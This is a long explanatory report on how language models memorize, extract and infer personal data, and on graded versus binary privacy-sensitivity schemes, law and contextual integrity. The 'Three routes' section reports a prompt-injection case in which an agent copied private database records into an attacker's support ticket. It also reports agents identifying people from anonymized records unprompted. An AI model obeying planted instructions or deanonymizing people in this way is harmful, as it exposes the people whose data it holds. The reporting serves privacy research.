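# Graded and Binary Sensitivity: What Language Models Memorize and Disclose

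## What language models retain and what they reveal

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots run on these models, as do software agents that read email or search files for a user. Developers train the models on enormous collections of text, which contain a lot of personal information (information about an identifiable person, whether or not it is secret) because people often write about themselves and each other. Users add more when they share letters or medical questions with a chatbot. Some of this information can later appear in an answer to someone who should not have it.

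Many safeguards against disclosure by language models classify information as either private or not private. The alternative is to treat sensitivity as a matter of degree. A medical diagnosis needs more protection than a job title, and how much more depends on who is asking and on the customs of the people concerned.

### Tokens, weights and training

A language model works on numbers, so a program first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and gives each its own number. The model is a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. In training, the model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright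 and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates this with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, where the adjustment makes "people" more likely after "There are few". Training continues this way to the end of the passage and through a vast number of others.

To generate text, a system gives the trained model a prompt, picks one of the probable next tokens, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. For example, a model trained on fairy tales will probably continue "once upon a" with "time" (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024, *The Files are in the Computer*).

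This procedure does not distinguish between learning English and learning one particular page. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that the patterns in a model can be very abstract or very specific, and that the most specific patterns are the text itself. The linguist Noam Chomsky made up the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" to be grammatical and meaningless. The Copyright Office cites a test in which Meta's Llama 3 model, given "Colorless", assigned "green" a probability of 20% and each later word a probability above 90%. General knowledge of English would not make "furiously" nearly certain after "Colorless green ideas sleep". The model has memorized the sentence, meaning that it assigns this specific training text a much higher probability than comparable text outside its training data.

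AI companies and publishers disagree about how much language models memorize. Google told the Copyright Office that "there is no copy of the training data" in a model, and OpenAI called memorization rare, "a bug, not a feature". Meta cited a study with a training collection of over 200 million documents, which found a rate of about one percent. The Office replied that one percent may not be trivial at this scale. Larger models memorize more, and so do models trained on the same text many times. Unusual text is also more likely to be memorized, which is a privacy concern because private details about people are often unusual.

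Language models also memorize some text that appears only a few times in their training data. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studies Pythia, a family of models whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. It compares memorized passages that occurred more than five times in the training data with those that occurred five times or fewer. Updates from other text kept weakening the model's memory of the frequent passages, which seem to have survived because training kept repeating them. On average, those updates interfered little with the rare passages, so the model retained them without reinforcement. In both groups, the model's predictions diverged from those for comparable unmemorized text within the first one percent of training. The study can't show how often models memorize rare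 text, because it covered only 32 passages in each group, all chosen because the model had memorized them. It does show that a detail isn't safe from memorization merely because it appears on only a couple of web pages.

In their October 2025 position paper *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li argue that the danger from text in the main round of training is overrated, especially for passages that occur fewer than four times. They worry more about fine-tuning, the later rounds of training on smaller collections that often include users' own data, and cite research in which memorization rose from 0–5% to 60–75%. The two positions are broadly compatible, since models seldom reproduce rare text from the main round of training but sometimes do.

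A model may never reproduce text it has memorized, so extraction, which means getting a model to output memorized text, is narrower than memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, judging by how much more probable its passages were than those of a newer novel by the same author. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, however, the model would reliably reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word. The faintest memorized passages would take around 3 × 10²¹ attempts.

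### Three routes to an answer

Personal information in an answer can come from training or from session material, which reaches the model without changing its weights. Session material includes documents a user attaches, mailboxes they connect, web search results the system adds to the prompt, and, in many assistants, memories of earlier conversations. The model can pass this material on to the wrong reader. Mireshghallah and Li describe an attack on a coding agent that had full access to a database. The attacker wrote instructions into a support ticket, and the agent followed them, copying private records into the same ticket for the attacker to read. Disclosure can also happen without malice. For example, an assistant in voice mode may read out a private detail while other people are in the room.

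The remaining route is inference, where the model works out something that the text it is given doesn't state. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave models ordinary Reddit posts and asked for the writers' location, income, sex and similar attributes. The models' first guesses were right up to 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. Since then, agents have moved from guessing attributes to naming people. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, a benchmark by Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), an agent received anonymized records and a second source that shared some harmless clues with them. The instructions asked for routine analysis and did not mention identifying anyone. Claude 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced several times, still named the right person in 16 of 20 cases.

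Ko and colleagues also gave a web-connected agent 40 of the search histories that AOL released in 2006, excluding any in which people had searched for their own names. The agent identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. The researchers had picked histories rich in places, jobs and unusual hobbies, so this 25% rate is not an estimate of the general risk. But the method also works at larger scale. The experiments in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) linked pseudonymous accounts to one another, and at best found 68% of the true matches with 90% of the proposed matches correct. The best method without a language model found almost none.

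### Why one safeguard leaves the other routes open

Developers can do a good deal to limit what models memorize in training. *Apertus* (2025) describes an openly published pair of models trained with Goldfish Loss, a technique that skips selected tokens when the training program calculates adjustments to the model, so the model never practises an unbroken run of any passage. The developers planted books in the training data, some of them up to 128 times, and the finished models reproduced them no more closely than chance resemblance would predict.

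That result doesn't apply to a letter that a user pastes into the session. An Apertus model that had memorized nothing could still quote the letter to the wrong person or work out who wrote it. Strict permissions on a mailbox also don't protect an address already in the weights. A filter that compares answers with a store of known texts will catch copies but miss deductions, which have no original to match. Removing names prevents the simplest disclosures on all three routes but does little to prevent inference, as the AOL histories show. Ko and colleagues suppressed identification in their benchmark with a privacy instruction, but the agents then did worse at their task.

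Research on AI and privacy concentrates on two risks. Mireshghallah and Li had a language model sort 1,322 papers on the subject from 2016 to 2025. About 48% dealt with leakage from training data. Another 44% dealt with exposure of whole chat transcripts that doesn't involve the model itself, such as a breach at the provider. About 6% dealt with inference, and 2% with leaks through session material.

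### Two boxes or a scale

A binary scheme labels each item as sensitive or not and protects all sensitive items equally. A hospital uses one when, before sharing its notes, it removes listed identifiers such as names, telephone numbers and social security numbers and leaves the rest. Treating everything on the open web as public and everything else as private is also binary. A chatbot applies a binary scheme to its replies if it refuses every question about a named person's health and answers all other questions in full.

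A computer can apply these rules with little computation, and an auditor can check them. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) grant that removal works for information with a fixed format whose sensitivity doesn't vary with context, but show that little private information is like this. In their example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce. Deleting Alice's messages leaves Bob's text to Charlie about the divorce. It also leaves Bob's question to Alice about custody of the children, which reveals the divorce without mentioning it.

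A graded scheme gives each piece of information a sensitivity grade on an ordered scale of how much protection it needs. Brown and colleagues write that "privacy is not a binary variable" and place data on a spectrum from fully public, such as Wikipedia, to fully private, such as one person's search history. A company's phone number is harmless, but a private individual's is sensitive. A crisis counsellor must keep a client's messages confidential, yet may tell the emergency services if the client is in danger. These examples draw on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of its social setting.

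### One person, three facts, three askers

Suppose a shipping firm's assistant can read the staff directory and personnel files. From these it can learn that an employee named Ines Halvorsen is a purchasing manager, what her mobile number is, and that she has epilepsy. A colleague, a doctor treating her urgently, and a stranger each ask for all three facts. Assume the assistant can confirm who each person is, which is a separate problem in practice. Most people would want it to respond roughly as follows.

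| | Colleague | Doctor treating her | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job title | Tell | Tell | Tell |
| Mobile number | Tell, for a work matter | Tell | Offer to pass on a message |
| Diagnosis | Say at most that she is on leave | Tell | Withhold, without confirming that there is one |

A binary scheme has to put one label on each row, and no choice of labels gets all nine answers right. If it marks both the number and the diagnosis as sensitive, the colleague can't call her and the doctor gets neither. Those are three cases of over-withholding, and keeping the diagnosis from the doctor is dangerous. If it marks only the diagnosis, the doctor still doesn't get it, and the stranger now gets her number. With no labels, the stranger learns everything and the colleague learns about the epilepsy.

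A yes-or-no answer can still handle eight of the nine cells acceptably if it depends on the asker as well as the fact. In the ninth, a stranger who wants the number gets a flat refusal, which is unhelpful but harmless. Much of the apparent argument for degrees is therefore an argument for considering context. Degrees also add in-between answers, such as offering to pass on a message, and a way to rank mistakes, since leaking the diagnosis is much worse than leaking the number. It is far from obvious that these benefits justify the added complexity.

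The diagnosis could also reach the stranger by any of the three routes. Ines may have posted on a patients' forum that ended up in the training data. Her manager may have an email about her sick leave. Or the assistant may see only a calendar with regular neurology appointments and a note that she has stopped driving, and infer the diagnosis from them.

### How much to retain, how much to say

How hard to prevent retention and how much to disclose are separate decisions. Developers make the first during training, before anyone has asked a question, so it can depend on the fact but not on who asks. For example, the weights cannot retain a patient's diagnosis for her doctor but not for everyone else. The main formal tool for limiting retention is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one unit of data can change what training produces. The system makes the second decision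 each time it answers, when it may have some idea of who is asking and why.

People protect secrets almost entirely by judging when to speak, since, as Brown and colleagues observe, they remember the secrets perfectly well. A system can do something similar. Cooper and Grimmelmann explain that memorized data can stay inside a model while the software around it controls what gets out. This fails once the weights are public, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters. The Copyright Office reports over six million downloads of one version of Llama 3 in a single month. The developer of such a model can rely only on limiting what it retains. Material supplied during a session was never in the training data, so the model can protect it only by deciding what to say.

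Grading either decision may not protect people better, or answer them more usefully, than one well-placed threshold would. Someone has to assign the grades, and sensible people will disagree about them. The text often lacks the context needed to settle a case, and each extra level creates more room for mistakes and more to audit. If most of the information people care about lies near one end of the scale or the other, a graded scheme could take much more work than a binary one and reach nearly the same answers.

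## Ways to grade sensitivity

A grader has to decide what the grade measures. Existing schemes use five bases, and each differently treats the epilepsy of Ines Halvorsen, the shipping firm's purchasing manager.

| Basis | What raises the grade | Ines's epilepsy |
|---|---|---|
| Type of data | The fact belongs to a listed category, such as health | High, whoever asks |
| Expected harm | Someone is likely to use the fact in a damaging way | High if a manager is choosing whom to promote, low if a doctor is choosing a drug |
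| Identifiability | A reader can easily trace the fact to one person | High beside her name, low in a count of staff with epilepsy |
| Certainty | Good evidence supports the fact | High in a medical certificate, lower as a guess from her calendar |
| Information flow | The transfer departs from the norms of its setting | High if it goes to a stranger, low if it goes to her doctor |

Most schemes combine several of these, and many of their oddities appear where two bases disagree.

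### Lists of sensitive types

The best-known list of sensitive data is in Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It covers racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data that identifies someone. *Data Is What Data Does* (Solove, 2024) notes that similar categories recur in privacy laws around the world. Organisations may not process such data unless one of ten exceptions applies. These exceptions, which include explicit consent and medical care, let the law take context into account. Less strict general rules govern all other personal data, so the GDPR has roughly two grades of personal data, and trade union membership gets the same grade as an HIV diagnosis.

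In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding to those exceptions in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal contains a new Article 9(2)(k), which ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes as an exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets. In February 2026 the data protection authorities asked for clarity about its scope, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The Commission had also drafted a change to the sensitive categories themselves but left it out of the final version. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, reports that the chair of the umbrella group of European data protection authorities was "quite relieved" by the omission.

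The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus in October 2026. It would allow sensitive data in AI training and biometric verification under new safeguards, as White (2026) reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, and only then can the two negotiate. Article 9 remains unamended until they finish. In June 2026 the Council also gave final approval to amendments to the EU's AI Act, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such legislation, the amendments include a legal basis for using sensitive categories to detect bias. Both measures vary the protection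 by use but leave Article 9's list of sensitive categories unchanged, so EU law is in effect adding finer grades while keeping its two labels.

Inference makes any such list hard to apply. Harmless-looking data counts as sensitive if it lets someone infer a listed fact, and Solove concludes that modern analytics probably make all personal data sensitive. Staab and colleagues' experiments with Reddit posts support his conclusion. A regulator who reads the list strictly would treat nearly all personal data as sensitive, while one who reads it loosely would leave out Ines's neurology appointments. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank with corporate members, argues in *Simplification that Delivers* (2026) that the strict reading draws compliance work away from the risks that matter to people.

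### Five levels in China's health standard

Article 9 puts all health data in a single class. China's national guide to health data security, GB/T 39725-2020, divides it into five levels and specifies who may use the data at each level. *Context-Aware Classification and Grading of Sensitive Information in Online Conversational Health Data* (Yan and Liu, 2026) describes the levels as follows.

| Level | Data | Who may use it |
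|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Data that anyone can get on the internet | Anyone |
| 2. General sensitivity | Data that nobody can trace to a person | A fairly wide group, such as doctors doing approved research |
| 3. Relatively high sensitivity | Partly de-identified data that someone might still trace to a person | A medium-sized group, such as an authorised project team |
| 4. High sensitivity | Data that directly identifies a person | A small group, such as the relevant medical staff |
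| 5. Special diseases | Details of particular diseases, such as HIV and other sexually transmitted infections | A very small group, such as the staff treating the patient, under strict controls |

In the standard's examples, a person's date of birth, age or employer is level 3, and their name, phone number, photograph or hobbies are level 4. Among treatment records, the name of a test is level 2, the test report is level 3 and a detailed history of hospital stays is level 4.

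Unlike a binary scheme, the middle levels let a hospital give a project team level 3 data without treating the team like the patient's own doctors or like the general public. But the scale mostly tracks identifiability from levels 1 to 4, then switches to the type of disease at level 5, presumably because exposure of these diseases does more damage. A named patient's broken wrist would be level 4, and so would her cancer unless someone decides that cancer is a "special disease". The difference between those two facts matters a good deal to the patient, but whether the scale reflects it again depends on a list of diseases.

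### Confirmed, suspected and ruled out

GB/T 39725-2020 deals mainly with electronic medical records and has no rule for diseases that patients merely mention, as they often do in online consultations. If someone asks whether a rash could be syphilis, a program that looks up "syphilis" in a table will give the question level 5. Yan and Liu therefore add rules about certainty and detail. In their study, special diseases are HIV/AIDS, syphilis, gonorrhoea, genital warts and genital herpes.

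| What the conversation contains | Grade |
|---|---|
| A confirmed special disease in a specific person, or a confirmed positive result on a sensitive test | 5 |
| A full name | 4 |
| A negative or inconclusive test result, a surname, an exact date, a detailed address | 3 |
| A special disease that is suspected, ruled out or hypothetical, the name of a test, a month or year, a rough address | 2 |
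| A special disease discussed in general, with no particular person involved | No grade |

Under these rules, "the patient has confirmed HIV infection" is level 5. "The patient is suspected of having HIV infection" and a statement that a doctor has ruled out HIV are both level 2. This keeps hospitals from restricting every conversation that mentions HIV, which would make much of the data useless for research.

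The drop of three levels is hard to justify by harm, though. An employer who hears that someone may have HIV can act on the suspicion without waiting for a test. Even a ruled-out diagnosis reveals that a doctor saw some reason to check. The rules also grade similar news differently, since a negative test result is level 3 and a disease that the doctor has ruled out is level 2, although the two often mean the same thing. And a fact that a language model infers, as the shipping firm's assistant might from Ines's calendar, is by nature a suspicion, so a scheme that grades suspicions low gives inferred facts its weakest protection. It might be better to scale the harm by how likely the fact is to be true, so that an even chance of HIV counts about half as much as a confirmed case, which is still a lot.

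To test whether models can apply the rules, Yan and Liu designed 300 contrastive pairs. The sentences in each pair share a key phrase and differ in only one respect. In 100 pairs the difference is negation ("diagnosed with syphilis" against "syphilis has been ruled out"), and in another 100 it is uncertainty. Fifty pairs differ in whose health they describe, as in "I have tested positive" and "My mother has tested positive". The last fifty differ in the amount of detail, for example a full name or only a surname. The model sees the two sentences separately and in random order, so it can't work out the intended contrast by comparing them. It gets full credit only if it grades both correctly. A looser score checks only whether it graded the right sentence higher, or graded both the same where the rules require that.

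Alongside the pairs, the design includes about 500 mentions from real consultations on a Chinese medical website. Each model grades them twice, first from the phrase alone and then with the surrounding dialogue, so the difference measures how much the context helps. Yan and Liu also plan to count two errors separately: giving a true level 5 item a grade of 3 or lower, and giving level 5 to a disease that nobody has confirmed. The paper reports no results from this design because the planned evaluation of several models is still to come. In their earlier experiments, models sometimes gave level 5 to diseases that doctors had ruled out and missed some positive results.

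A high score would show only that a model can spot a negation and follow an instruction, because the prompt explicitly reserves level 5 for confirmed cases. It wouldn't show that level 2 is the right grade for a suspicion. The test also includes two simple programs, which make a more interesting comparison. One looks up the type of data, and the other adds fixed rules for words of negation and doubt. If the fixed rules do as well as the models, a hospital would have little reason to use anything more complicated.

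### Reading the surrounding data

Much of the work on sensitive data consists of scanning datasets before they are shared, to find things to remove. Conventional scanners look for types of data, so they flag every address, whether it belongs to a family or to a company's head office. In *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025) first have a language model guess the type of each column in a table from its name and five sample values. If the type is on a list of personal identifiers, the model then uses the whole table as context to grade how readily the column identifies a person. The top grade is for data that definitely identifies a person, the middle grade for data that might do so in combination with other columns, and the bottom grade for data that can't.

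Telkamp and Hulsebos tested the method on 2,061 columns from 66 real tables, which they labelled by hand. The method found 94% of the sensitive columns, compared with 63% for commercial tools, and raised fewer false alarms. The result is good evidence that context improves detection, but weaker evidence for the value of three levels, because finding sensitive columns is a yes-or-no task.

Grading by identifiability also misses some harms. The coordinates of a hospital don't identify any person, and in most countries they are on a public map, but in a war zone they can help someone bomb the hospital. For these cases, Telkamp and Hulsebos's system first retrieves outside rules, such as the information-sharing protocol that aid organisations follow in a particular country. The model then assigns one of four levels, up to "severe", and cites the passage that supports its choice. Humanitarian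 data experts who tried the system found these explanations useful for auditing datasets by hand.

In its general form, the method estimates P(V = sensitive | C_I, C_E), the probability that the data V is sensitive given the context inside the document, C_I, and the context outside it, C_E. Each range of probabilities corresponds to a level such as "non-sensitive" or "medium sensitive". However, the probability that data is sensitive is different from how sensitive it is. Suppose one column has a 40% chance of containing patients' HIV results and another certainly contains their dates of birth. The dates get the higher probability, yet most people would guard the first column more carefully. In the experiments, the model avoids this problem by picking a level directly from written definitions.

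### Grading by harm

Solove proposes replacing categories of sensitive data with protection proportionate to the harm and risk of collecting, using or sharing the data, because what matters about data is what someone does with it. On this view, a grade is an estimate of expected harm, which is the sum of each bad outcome's severity multiplied by its probability.

His approach handles several cases that a list can't. A private phone number isn't in any special category but can be dangerous if a stalker gets it. The hospital's coordinates get a high grade in a war and a low one in peacetime. Ines's diagnosis gets a low grade on its way to the doctor treating her, so nobody has to write an exception for doctors. The inference problem also becomes manageable, because a calendar needs strong protection only where someone is likely to draw the inference and misuse it.

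Measuring the harm is much harder. In a commentary called *Privacy and Data Security Harms*, Solove complains that when a company breaks its privacy policy and shares someone's data, courts mostly find that the person has suffered no harm, even if the company was reckless. The legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog cites work by Solove and Danielle Citron on why courts have struggled to see data breaches as harmful. If judges used harm to set the level of protection today, many privacy violations would get a grade near zero. A list avoids this problem because the patient doesn't have to prove any damage. Solove can fairly answer that the courts' idea of harm is too narrow and that his standard includes risk. But then his standard depends on institutions changing how they recognise harm, and that change has been slow.

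During training, nobody knows who will ask the model for a piece of information, so any estimate of harm is an average over all possible askers, and a category such as "health" may be the best available guess. A list of sensitive categories is therefore suited to deciding what a model should retain, while expected harm is suited to deciding what it should say. If the company that profits from the data grades its own risks, a fixed list also at least gives outsiders something to check.

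### Contextual integrity

Under the theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether a transfer of information is appropriate, not on whether the information is secret. A patient who tells a doctor everything has lost no privacy, while sharing facts that many others already know can still violate a person's privacy. In *Position*, a paper on how AI researchers use the theory, Yan Shvartzshnaider and Vasisht Duddu (2025) stress that a "context" in the theory is a whole sphere of social life, such as health care, education or friendship, with its own roles, activities, norms and values.

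Five parameters describe an information flow:

- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves, such as "in confidence" or "because the law requires it"

When a patient gives a doctor her medical history for a check-up, she is both subject and sender. All five parameters matter, because "a doctor receives a patient's medical history" describes both a harmless check-up and a doctor buying a neighbour's records.

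The next step is to compare the flow with the existing norms of that context. *Privacy in Context*, an online glossary by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, gives three possible outcomes. If the flow follows the norms, it is in conformance and the analysis stops. If it departs from a norm, it is a breach, which is a violation at first sight. If no norm covers it, there is a lacuna, or gap.

If a flow of information breaches a norm, or no norm covers it, the analyst evaluates it against wider values. They consider who gains and who loses, including any shift in power, then moral and political principles such as autonomy, fairness and democracy, and finally whether the flow serves the purposes of the context itself. A flow that breaches a norm can still pass this test. In the United States, for example, doctors must report certain diseases to the health authorities. Patients may see this as a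 betrayal of confidence, but the reports serve public health.

If the shipping firm's assistant tells a colleague about Ines's epilepsy, it breaches the norm that personnel files are confidential. The breach looks unjustified because the colleague gains little, Ines may lose standing at work, and other employees may stop telling the firm about conditions that affect their safety. If a hospital doctor asks the assistant about Ines in an emergency, the case is probably a lacuna, since few workplaces have a settled norm about software that answers doctors' questions. The evaluation then clearly favours telling the doctor.

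### Whether a flow can have a grade

This procedure classifies flows as conformance, breach or lacuna, with no degrees between them, and assigns no grade to epilepsy itself. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu hold that violations come from inappropriate flows and that protecting particular types of data is misguided. On a strict reading, contextual integrity therefore rules out both Article 9's list and China's five levels.

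The theory still leaves some room for degrees, because its evaluation weighs gains against losses, which can be large or small. People also judge flows by degree when surveyed. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) describes a survey by Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi, which asked 598 people about what AI systems might infer about someone. Participants found it more appropriate to pass on inferences about the person's present than predictions about the distant future, especially where identity or major life events were concerned. Time isn't among the theory's five parameters, so it may need to be added.

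One way to get a scale out of the theory is to attach a number to the flow. Let p be the probability that a given flow is appropriate, which a researcher might estimate from the share of people in the relevant community who would accept it. A system then needs to know how high p must be before it speaks. Suppose that telling does an amount of good B if the flow is appropriate and an amount of harm H if it isn't, and that withholding does neither. Telling is better on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which rearranges to

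p > H / (H + B).

If wrongly disclosing Ines's phone number would do as much harm as properly disclosing it would do good, the assistant should give it out whenever p is above 0.5. If wrongly disclosing her diagnosis would do nineteen times as much harm as properly disclosing it would do good, p has to be above 0.95. So the sensitivity of the fact itself, which the theory had set aside, determines the threshold. Grading would be unnecessary if the ratio of harm to benefit were about the same for every fact, because a single threshold on p would then be enough.

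The number p can be misleading because a value of 0.6 could describe one community in which most people are mildly in favour, or two communities with firm and opposite norms, where no one holds the view that the average suggests. Majorities can also be unjust. Nissenbaum has warned that norms may reflect "the oppressive victories of some interests over others", which is why her theory has an evaluation step after the comparison with norms.

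Estimates of p from a language model may also be unreliable because, according to Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, models' ratings of appropriateness change when someone rephrases the question or reorders the answers on the rating scale. They suggest asking the question in many versions and accepting an answer only if a clear majority of them produce it. Shvartzshnaider also worked on an auditing metric based on contextual integrity in *Privacy Bias in Language Models* (2024).

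Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) raise a broader objection to scales in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*. Some tools that clean up a user's prompt before it reaches a chatbot offer a setting that trades privacy against usefulness. Ganesh and colleagues argue that this assumes a single continuum, whereas privacy risks depend on context and users read the same scale differently. This is a serious objection to using one scale for everything, but it has less force against scoring a single described flow of information, because the description already fixes the context.

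### Borrowed vocabulary

Contextual integrity is popular among AI researchers, but critics think that many of them have adopted only its terms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu used four requirements to assess nine papers that apply the theory to language models. Seven described flows with all five parameters. Only one treated privacy as the appropriateness of flows, and the rest fell back on older ideas such as preventing leaks of "sensitive" data or sharing as little as possible. None of the nine worked from real norms or evaluated whether the norms were legitimate. Ganesh and colleagues repeat the charge that research "washes" the theory, and they call the theory "a distant ideal" for protecting prompts.

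The dispute about norms matters most for grading, because the papers replaced norms with substitutes that are easy to turn into labels. Some used laws, such as the US health privacy statute HIPAA. But a legal act can still violate privacy, as when someone photographs a stranger on a train. Others used people's ratings of scenarios. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reply that ratings record preferences, while a norm can serve a collective good that many individuals would rather not contribute to, as with the reporting of diseases. A third group used the rule that a system should share only what its task requires, which would let an assistant pass on a diagnosis whenever that helped to finish the job.

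Shvartzshnaider and Duddu concede that the nine papers they criticize are not obsolete and that surveys are a reasonable starting point. They also accept using parts of the framework to check legal compliance or measure preferences, if researchers say that is what they are doing. Some already do. For example, one of the nine papers used its own authors as judges and warned that their judgements might not reflect norms.

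An ethical evaluation may also be too much to expect of a benchmark. In Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's own procedure, the analysis ends if a flow conforms to norms, so a test of whether an assistant follows settled norms can omit the evaluation. The evaluation is still needed for flows that breach a norm or that no norm covers, and AI assistants probably create many of the latter. The critics propose deliberation among groups such as academics, officials and people from industry. This would take time, and it isn't obvious that those groups would describe a community's norms more accurately than a survey of its members.

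Ganesh and colleagues consider a more practical defence, that an imperfect general tool is better than none. They answer that such a tool may create a false sense of security and lead people to share more than they otherwise would. Their review gives some reason for concern. Of 31 papers on protecting prompts, over three-quarters proposed a method for all uses, and more than half did not discuss its limitations. All 11 publicly available tools they found were for general chatbot use. Ganesh and colleagues prefer separate deployments for separate purposes, such as a health version of a chatbot with its own data rules. They respond only briefly to the objection that a model could learn the context, citing an argument that technical tools can't do this without wider social institutions.

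### Contextual standards in court

The law professor Mihailis Diamantis (2025) grants in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that the theory may be the best available, but predicts that as a legal rule it would help companies against the people whose data they hold. Even a neutral judge who sincerely tried to apply it would have to weigh freedom, efficiency, security, democracy and other values, with no ranking among them, and still reach a yes-or-no verdict. The judge would also have to decide what the context is. Supporters of the theory compare Google's search engine to a public library and conclude that Google should keep searches confidential. Google would probably say that its users are customers, or an audience for advertisers. When a standard leaves this much open, the side with better lawyers and more experts tends to win.

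Even comparing search engines to libraries can work against users. Diamantis had to show his driver's licence when he took his son to get a library card, and giving a false identity would have been a felony in Iowa. If a search engine is like a library, Google could argue that it may require people to identify themselves before searching.

His other main argument is that mistakes against privacy tend to last, unlike mistakes in its favour. If a judge wrongly blocks a company's practice, the company can change it slightly and try again. But if a judge wrongly allows one, people come to expect it, and it becomes the norm for judging the next case. Companies can also avoid court by changing their practices in steps too small for anyone to sue over. The glossary's procedure seems open to this, since it doesn't require evaluating a flow that conforms to current norms, however those norms came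 about.

Diamantis makes a prediction about courts that no body of decided cases supports, and he admits that rival standards have flaws. A consent rule, for example, lets companies do almost anything they disclose in terms that hardly anyone reads. Still, he is right that violations of simpler rules are easier to identify. A secret data practice plainly violates a consent rule, whereas under contextual integrity a company can always argue about values.

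Defenders of contextual integrity have partly conceded the point. Diamantis quotes Nissenbaum, who acknowledges that the framework seems to offer "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice" but hopes that strong social contexts will resist them. At the June 2026 meeting that Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider record, Noah Apthorpe used the term "context gaming" for companies shaping users' expectations until a doubtful information flow looks normal. He proposed pairing contextual integrity with data minimisation, the GDPR principle that an organisation should collect only what it needs for a stated purpose. A company can also game data minimisation by inflating its purpose, but the two weaknesses are largely independent, so each test can catch abuses that the other misses.

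Research at the same meeting suggested that acceptance can be a poor guide to norms even without deliberate manipulation. Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty interviewed 19 high school students, most of whom were comfortable with how educational software handled their academic data. The students often assumed that anything their school adopted was safe, and many had no choice about using it. A grader who relied on a survey of those students would see high approval and set a low sensitivity grade.

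Diamantis suggests three repairs. Judges could adopt the point of view of the person whose data it is, they could rank the values, or the law could forbid some practices outright, such as facial recognition in public spaces, even if people get used to them. The third would add a binary rule that holds whatever the graded standard allows. For an AI system, the prohibition would have to specify a flow of information, because a ban on ever disclosing a diagnosis would keep it from the doctor treating Ines in an emergency. A narrower ban on giving an employee's diagnosis to a stranger would still protect her, and no company could evade it by redescribing the context.

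## How judgements of sensitivity differ between countries and communities

Every sensitivity grade depends on someone's judgement of how much a fact matters. If people everywhere judged alike, one set of grades could serve an AI system with users in many countries. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from surveys in which people rate types of data, such as a phone number or a medical history, without knowing who would receive the data or why.

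### Rating types of data

Markos, Milne and Peltier (2017), in *Information Sensitivity and Willingness to Provide Continua*, had consumers in the United States and Brazil rate the sensitivity of 42 types of data on a ten-point scale. Brazilians rated most types as less sensitive than Americans did and were more willing to share them. Schomakers, Lidynia and colleagues, in *Internet users’ perceptions of information sensitivity*, ran a similar survey in Germany in 2018. They dropped ten types, some because German focus groups didn't understand them and others because they matter less in Germany, where, for example, a driver's licence doesn't serve as an identity card. They added eight, including browsing history and medication. Respondents rated sensitivity on a six-point scale, which the researchers converted to ten points.

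Two later teams adapted the list. In *An Investigation into the Sensitivity of Personal Information and Implications for Disclosure*, Belen-Saglam, Nurse and Hodges added types of information that privacy laws single out, such as trade union membership, and surveyed a British sample that matched the population by age, sex and ethnicity. In *Perception of Information Sensitivity for Internet Users in Saudi Arabia*, Almotairi and Bataineh (2020) surveyed Saudi internet users in Arabic.

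| Country | Respondents | Types of data | Highest ratings | Lowest ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 592 | 40 | Passwords (9.3), financial account numbers (9.2) | Name of pet (3.0), hair colour (3.1) |
| Britain | 491 | 47 | Passwords, bank credentials, credit card number | Hair colour, gender, height |
| Saudi Arabia | 508 | 35 | Passwords (9.6), fingerprint (9.2) | Name of pet (2.4), religion (3.1) |

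Everyone in these samples uses the internet and was willing to fill in an online questionnaire. The samples therefore miss people who guard their data too closely to do so, which probably lowers the ratings. The Saudi sample is also unusually educated, with 84% holding a university degree, and two-thirds of the sample are men.

### The same order at different levels

The average rating across all types was 6.95 in the United States, 6.68 in Germany and 5.55 in Brazil. Schomakers and colleagues did not test whether these differences are statistically significant. The gap between Brazil and the other two countries is large enough that it is probably real, but the small gap between Germany and the United States could come from converting a six-point scale to a ten-point scale.

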